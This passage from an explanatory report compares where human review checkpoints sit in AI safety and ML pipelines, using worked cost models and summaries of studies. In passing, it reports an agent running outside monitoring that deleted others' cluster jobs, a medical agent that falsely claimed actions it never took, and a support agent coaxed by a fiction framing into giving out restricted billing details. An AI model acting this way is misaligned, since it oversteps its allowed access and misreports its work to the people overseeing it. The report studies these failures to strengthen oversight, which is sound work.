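Version records help the team trace an error after someone finds it. The record for each release should identify the threat definition, training data, judging rules, test labels and the guardrail that helped select the data. A team that discovers a faulty gambling definition can then find every later version that used it. The record won't show that the definition is wrong, and it omits copies the team doesn't know about, such as ones people made before Anthropic added its canary string.

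Such records must also be kept when other safeguards are off. In another Anthropic incident, an agent outside the company's monitoring deleted many other jobs on a computing cluster, and staff could not establish exactly what it had intended because logs were missing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends separating logging from the switches that control blocking, so that turning off one does not turn off the other.

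Rollback is quick and stops a broadly faulty model from doing more harm. If Sangfor's new guardrail let nearly everything through, it would be sensible to restore the previous version at once. For a narrow fault in an older round, the team would usually do better to keep the current version in service while it corrects the data and trains a replacement. To do that, the team needs to store each round's data separately and keep the samples that SESG discarded, in case it has to repeat the selection.

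None of these precautions prevents the same mistake from recurring. After its recent incidents, Anthropic began to change the systems that had allowed them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and wider monitoring of how the company uses its own models.

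## Checkpoint layouts compared

A team can undo only part of the damage from a bad release, so it still needs to catch most errors beforehand. In the earlier three-stage example, where inspectors never made mistakes, a single check before release was the best layout and took 6 hours per round. Real reviewers miss errors, and each is better placed to catch some kinds than others.

### The three-stage example with fallible reviewers

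The example keeps its invented error rates of 0.10 per round in the threat definition, 0.06 in the data and 0.04 in training. Each check still takes 2 hours, each escaped error adds 1,000 hours, and rework takes 2, 10 or 20 hours at the first, second or third checkpoint. The detection rates below are also invented, so the results do not estimate the hours any real pipeline would need.

| Checkpoint | Definition errors caught | Data errors caught | Training errors caught |
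|---|---|---|---|
| After definition | 80% | – | – |
| After data | 40% | 80% | – |
| Before release | 10% | 60% | 90% |

The release reviewer catches only one definition error in ten because the test scores depend partly on the same definition. A reviewer who reads the data catches more of them, since a label can look wrong even when it fits the definition. The calculation assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of one another and that losses from separate errors add up.

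For a layout with one check after the definition and another before release, the calculation is:

- The two checks take 2 + 2 = 4 hours.
- The definition reviewer catches 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 errors per round. Rework takes 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 hours.
- The release reviewer catches 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 definition errors, 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036 data errors and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 training errors. Rework takes 0.074 × 20 = 1.48 hours.
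- The remaining 0.018 definition errors, 0.024 data errors and 0.004 training errors escape. They cost 0.046 × 1,000 = 46 hours.

The total is 4 + 0.16 + 1.48 + 46 = 51.64 hours per round. The same method gives the cost of every layout.

| Checkpoints | Checks | Rework | Escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| After definition | 2 | 0.2 | 120 | 122.2 |
| After data | 2 | 0.9 | 112 | 114.9 |
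| Before release | 2 | 1.6 | 118 | 121.6 |
| After definition and before release | 4 | 1.6 | 46 | 51.6 |
| After data and before release | 4 | 1.9 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| After definition and after data | 4 | 0.7 | 64 | 68.7 |
| All three | 6 | 1.6 | 19.6 | **27.2** |

The total hours are nearly the same for the three single checkpoints, but for different reasons. A release check alone leaves 90 hours of loss from definition errors. A definition check alone reduces that loss to 20 hours but doesn't reduce the 100 hours from data and training. The data check has a slightly lower total because it catches errors from two stages.

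Layouts with two checks lose much less time than those with one because each check catches errors the other misses. The best pair is the definition check and the release check, which overlap least in the errors they catch. Rework takes less than 2 hours per round in every layout, so almost all the differences between layouts come from errors that get past review.

Spreading checks across stages helps much more than repeating the same check. If three independent reviewers each spent 2 hours on the release, with the detection rates above, the total would be 85.2 hours. They would catch nearly all the data and training errors but still miss 73% of the definition errors. Spreading the same six hours of review over the three stages brings the total down to 27.2 hours.

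### What would change the ranking

A small change in catch rates can alter the ranking of single checkpoints. A release check becomes the best one if it catches more than about 17% of definition errors instead of 10%. Half of all errors start in the definition, so each extra percentage point caught saves about an hour per round. A team might raise this rate by asking the release reviewer to judge some requests without reading the definition. Even if the reviewer caught half the definition errors, the total would still be 82.4 hours, so a second checkpoint would still be worth having.

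The picture also changes if definition errors last longer than other errors. A faulty definition can leave wrong labels in the training data for later rounds. If each escaped definition error lasts three rounds and costs 3,000 hours, the totals become:

| Checkpoints | All escaped errors cost 1,000 hours | Escaped definition errors cost 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| After definition | 122.2 | 162.2 |
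| After data | 114.9 | 234.9 |
| Before release | 121.6 | 301.6 |
| After definition and before release | 51.6 | 87.6 |
| After data and before release | 68.7 | 176.7 |
| After definition and after data | 68.7 | 92.7 |
| All three | 27.2 | 48.8 |

The release check goes from 7 hours behind the best single checkpoint to 139 hours behind, because it misses 0.09 definition errors per round and each now adds 2,000 more hours than before. It would have to catch 57% of definition errors to match the definition check. The definition check already becomes the best single checkpoint when an escaped definition error adds about 1,180 hours, 18% more than other escaped errors.

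Adding the middle check to the other two reduces escaped errors from 0.046 to 0.0196 per round. This saves 26.4 hours, so the check is worth adding unless it takes longer than that. Reading a whole batch at 20 seconds per sample would take 22 hours, so a 2-hour check covers only a small part of it. A detection rate of 80% is therefore realistic only for data errors that affect many samples.

The best pair of checks depends on what share of definition errors the definition reviewer catches. If it were below 61%, checks after data and before release would total fewer hours than the definition and release checks. At 39%, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in the coding study, the total would be 88.5 hours with the definition and release checks and 68.7 with the data and release checks. Using all three would still be the best layout, with a total of 49.5 hours.

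Shared blind spots would make the later checks less useful. Suppose every definition error that the first reviewer misses also gets past the other two. The layout with all three checks then takes 36.3 hours instead of 27.2, while the layout with only definition and release checks rises just from 51.6 hours to 53.6, because it depends little on the release reviewer to catch definition errors. The middle check would still be worthwhile if it took less than about 19 hours.

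### People who set the terms at the start

Sangfor's SESG involves people at the start of each round and again after two failures. The main argument for this layout is that a few hours of human judgment shape thousands of samples. It also makes the pipeline harder to poison and leaves staff the rest of their time for threats the software can't handle.

SESG's first step differs slightly from the definition check in the example because the blue team writes the threat definition itself. The team can therefore introduce a boundary error in the same two hours, as well as prevent one. Ming and colleagues don't describe a second reader for the definition. The handover after two failures can't be relied on to catch a boundary error, because it happens only after low test scores, and a wrong boundary may produce high ones.

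The start of the round also depends on what reaches the staff. When SESG's monitoring searches for kinds of harm that nobody has named yet, it passes on a group of unusual conversations only if the group contains at least 30. This keeps isolated oddities from taking up the team's time, but a rare harm may stay below the threshold and reach the staff only if a customer reports it.

Experts can also contribute early by designing the tests and letting software run them. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, calls this role "Human-on-the-Bridge." The open-source system tests AI agents by pressuring them over long conversations. An expert describes the agent's field, sets the goals and scoring rules, and can add traps for risks that the built-in library doesn't cover.

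The software then plans a conversation, conducts it and has three AI jurors score the full transcript. One juror is strict, one is lenient and one looks for hidden weaknesses. In one test, a medical agent said it had escalated a patient's case and added a clinical note, but the record of its actions showed it had done neither. The trap specified what evidence the software should look for, so even a small language model caught the false claim.

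This layout suits tests that a team wants to repeat for every version, because the expert's work can be reused. It misses any risk that the expert didn't anticipate and the trap library doesn't cover. People can review cases later, but the software selects which ones, such as severe failures and cases where the jurors' scores disagree.

Agreement among the jurors may be weaker evidence than it seems. The system calculates confidence as 1 minus one-tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the jurors give scores of 9, 8 and 4, confidence is 0.5. If they then read one another's reasons and the juror who gave the 4 raises it to 8, confidence becomes 0.9, whether that juror had been mistaken or had noticed something the others missed. In Bousetouane's experiments, the jurors in each setup also relied mainly on a single language model, so they could all miss the same problems.

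In Bousetouane's results, a customer support agent scored 6.6 out of 10 when a large model ran the tests and 9.0 when a small one did. He suggests that the small model missed subtle failures, such as a user getting restricted billing details by presenting the request as fiction. A team that used only the small model would have seen a high score and had little reason to look further, so these failures might not have reached a reviewer.

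### Approval just before action

Other designs put people immediately before the software changes something. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, propose one for pipelines that move data, train models and update business dashboards. When a pipeline fails, software diagnoses the fault and chooses a repair from an approved list. The risk of the repair determines who has to agree to it:

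- The software can retry a failed task without approval, up to five times a day for each pipeline.
- One engineer has to approve reloading a batch of data, and the software's confidence in its diagnosis must be at least 0.8.
- The software can only recommend a change to the structure of a database, which a person then carries out.

Retraining a model involves human review twice. In one example, a promotional campaign changes customers' behavior, and a model that predicts which customers will leave becomes less accurate. An engineer reads the evidence and approves retraining. The software then compares the new model with the old one, and the engineer decides whether to put the new one into service.

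This layout requires a person's consent for anything irreversible but lets routine repairs go ahead without it. The approver also gets a finished investigation instead of a bare alert. But the software under review produces that investigation, so if its diagnosis is wrong but plausible, the approver may agree to a repair for the wrong fault.

Eshun and colleagues warn that approvals "degrade into rubber stamps when the agent is usually right." In the three-stage example, if inattention halved all three of a release reviewer's detection rates, the total for a release check alone would rise from 121.6 to 161.8 hours. To keep the human check meaningful, Eshun and colleagues recommend that people regularly review some of the repairs that went through without approval and a sample of the software's diagnoses.

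The design also lets the team reduce human involvement over time. If the same diagnosis and repair recur, the team can turn them into a fixed rule and skip the diagnosis next time. This saves work if the repair was right. But a pipeline can recover by coincidence after a useless repair, so the design records whether a person or only the software confirmed each success.

### Mandatory gates throughout

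Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe, a pipeline for medical reviews, must wait for a person at five points. At four of them, people define the research question and the rules for including studies, settle disagreements about which studies qualify, choose the type of analysis, and judge the certainty of the evidence. The paper's text gives the fifth as interpreting the results, but its table of stages lists a review of questionable data extractions instead.

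Spreading gates out gives each reviewer a decision that requires expertise and a chance to catch errors near their source. Of these designs, it is the closest to the layout with all three checks, which is the cheapest in the example. But the pipeline can't finish without people, and five gates may not catch five times as many errors as one.

The cases a gate shows its reviewer matter as much as the number of gates. In meta-pipe, a language model screens each study twice, and people settle the disagreements. If the model wrongly rejects a relevant study both times, there is no disagreement, and a person who reviews only disagreements will not see the mistake. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that the two passes measure how stable the model's decisions are and do not replace two independent reviewers.

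Lin and Yeh describe the gates as a way to build trust when a research question is new, and do not claim that they improve the results. They also discuss otto-SR, a more fully automated alternative that reproduced 12 published reviews. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies in screening and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy. Lin and Yeh have no comparable figures for meta-pipe, so these results cannot show whether its gates would help.

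### Letting the software choose what people see

A team with little time can set up an automatic check to send low-confidence cases to human reviewers. FlowX.AI's document classifier does this with its least confident labels. This can make each hour of review far more productive.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a project to correct two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. An automatic judge checked the formulas to help set the order of human review. In one version of the method, the final formula was right in 93% of the cases the judge had accepted, 51% of those it had rejected, and 28% of those where software could not read its answer. These results support having people review the unreadable cases first, then the rejected ones, and the accepted ones last.

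Suppose the judge accepts 800 of 1,000 formulas, rejects 150 and gives an unreadable answer for 50. At those accuracy rates, about 162 formulas are wrong. A person who first reviews the 200 that the judge did not accept will see 109 of the errors, compared with about 32 in a random 200. A reviewer who stops there will miss the other 54 errors, which are among the formulas the judge accepted.

A wrong boundary in a threat definition could produce this kind of confident mistake, because the validation agent works from the same definition. Escalating low-confidence cases would then direct reviewers away from the problem. The confidence scores may also be unreliable, as Lin and Yeh acknowledge for the scores meta-pipe gives to extracted data.

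*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing what people examine. The study used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI model scored all ten, a rule selected a few for added human judgments, and a statistical model combined the AI scores with the human judgments to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

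Under their simplest model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

value = b² × v

Here v is the variation in human judgments that the AI's scores can't predict, and b is how strongly that leftover variation predicts the final score. If the AI always rates clarity 2 points higher than people do, v is zero for clarity even though the AI disagrees with people about every paper. Subtracting 2 points gives the human rating, so there is no reason to ask a person. It may be much more useful to ask about an aspect on which the AI gives nearly every paper the same score.

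Predictions from the AI's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on a 10-point scale. In one setup, adding human judgments on the three best aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly below the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten aspects without the AI. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave errors 0.08 to 0.17 points larger than the best rule did, and choosing two on which the AI and people were likely to disagree gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger.

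The best rule for choosing three aspects selected the same ones for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. So a fixed layout did as well as any that adapted to the individual paper. This is encouraging for a team that wants fixed checkpoints, though the result may be specific to these papers and these broad aspects.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to help extract human judgments from existing reviews, and in most of their tests they predicted scores from those same reviews. They expect lower accuracy in practice. Matching past reviewers' scores also doesn't show that the decisions were right.

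Their rule never selected ethics for human assessment, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, and a topic that rarely comes up explains little of the variation in scores. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such topics, regardless of the rule. This required one extra human judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. A safety team could likewise reserve some review time for rare but severe errors instead of allocating all of it by past error rates.

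### Random samples

Random sampling is the simplest protection against confident mistakes, because it selects cases regardless of how confident the software is. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random fraction of cases a full human review for this reason. The sample also provides an unbiased estimate of how often the automatic check is wrong, which reviewing only doubtful cases can't provide.

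A modest random sample is enough to find a widespread fault, such as Anthropic's 8% training error. If 50 random samples from the accepted group contain no errors, the team can be fairly confident that the error rate there is below 6%. This assumes that the reviewer can recognize an error, and a reviewer working from a faulty definition may not.

Sampling is a poor substitute for regular checks. Suppose a team picks one round in five at random and gives it all three checks from the example, but leaves the others unchecked. The average is 0.2 × 27.2 + 0.8 × 200 = 165.4 hours per round, far more than when every round is checked at a single point. Random review works better alongside other checkpoints, where a small sample can reveal problems they miss.

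### Which layouts have a tested alternative

Few developers have compared their layout with one that puts people somewhere else.

| Layout | What its developers or researchers compared | Did they move the human review? |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start and on failures (SESG) | An older manual process and another self-updating system | No |
| Experts who set up the tests (ProofAgent Harness) | Large and small models running the tests | No |
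| Approval just before action (self-healing pipeline) | No experiment | No |
| Five mandatory gates (meta-pipe) | Published features of other tools | No |
| Escalation by the software's confidence | Accuracy in accepted, rejected and unreadable cases | No |
| Random choice of what to review | Other rules for choosing aspects of a paper | Yes, but within one review task |

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether human checkpoints help in an AI pipeline for social science research. A person had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. With these checkpoints and fixed code for processing the data, 16% of runs failed, compared with 72% when a language model did everything.

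That comparison changed two things at once, so Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more trials to separate them. Each condition had 20 runs.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code processes the data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| A language model writes the code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The gates appear to help in both rows, but the numbers are small. The difference in the first row, four failures against seven, could easily be chance. A team would need about 140 runs per condition to detect a difference of that size reliably. At Sangfor's pace of 15 threats in two months, the 280 runs would take about three years.

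The definition of failure also favors the gates. If a person refused to publish a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success because the flaw was not published. That is reasonable for a safety check, but a reviewer who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. A fuller comparison would also count the sound studies that reviewers stopped, just as the layout formula accounts for false alarms.

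The experiment turned all three gates on or off together, so it can't show which had the largest effect. Zhu and colleagues do give a reason to place some of them early. A person who approves a method before seeing the results can't be swayed by an attractive finding. Likewise, a reviewer who sees a threat definition before the results can't be swayed by an F1 of 98.

One case shows why an early gate may not be enough. The pipeline proposed comparing rural and urban patients to study whether a rural health insurance program in China had reduced inflammation. The question seemed sound and passed the first gate. A later statistical test showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the program began, so the comparison could not isolate the program's effect. AI reviewers at first played this down, and the person at the final gate refused to approve the study.

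Takano's experiment on résumés also compared a human checkpoint with no checkpoint and with stricter instructions to the model. Takano placed a second checkpoint after the next stage, where the model wrote interview questions, but the main results cover only the first checkpoint. They show what review at that point can remove, but not whether the reviewer's time would have been better spent later.

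*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest test of where to place human review. In the study, 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers studied the effects of involving people at each stage. People helped repair flawed plans and correct errors during execution. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse, and they could come to trust plans that were plausible but wrong.

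These were everyday errands, so the results may not carry over to experts reviewing a threat definition. But they show that an early checkpoint can introduce errors, which the three-stage example leaves out. If a definition reviewer added one new error every 50 rounds and no later check caught it, that would add an average of 20 hours per round. The definition check would still be worth having alongside a release check, since it saves 70 hours.

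Evidence from working systems is even scarcer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organizations apply principles such as fairness and accountability when they run machine learning systems. Most of the methods applied to deployment and monitoring, and only one addressed data labeling. Few studies explained how to build human decisions into production work or evaluated how well people and AI worked together once the system was running.
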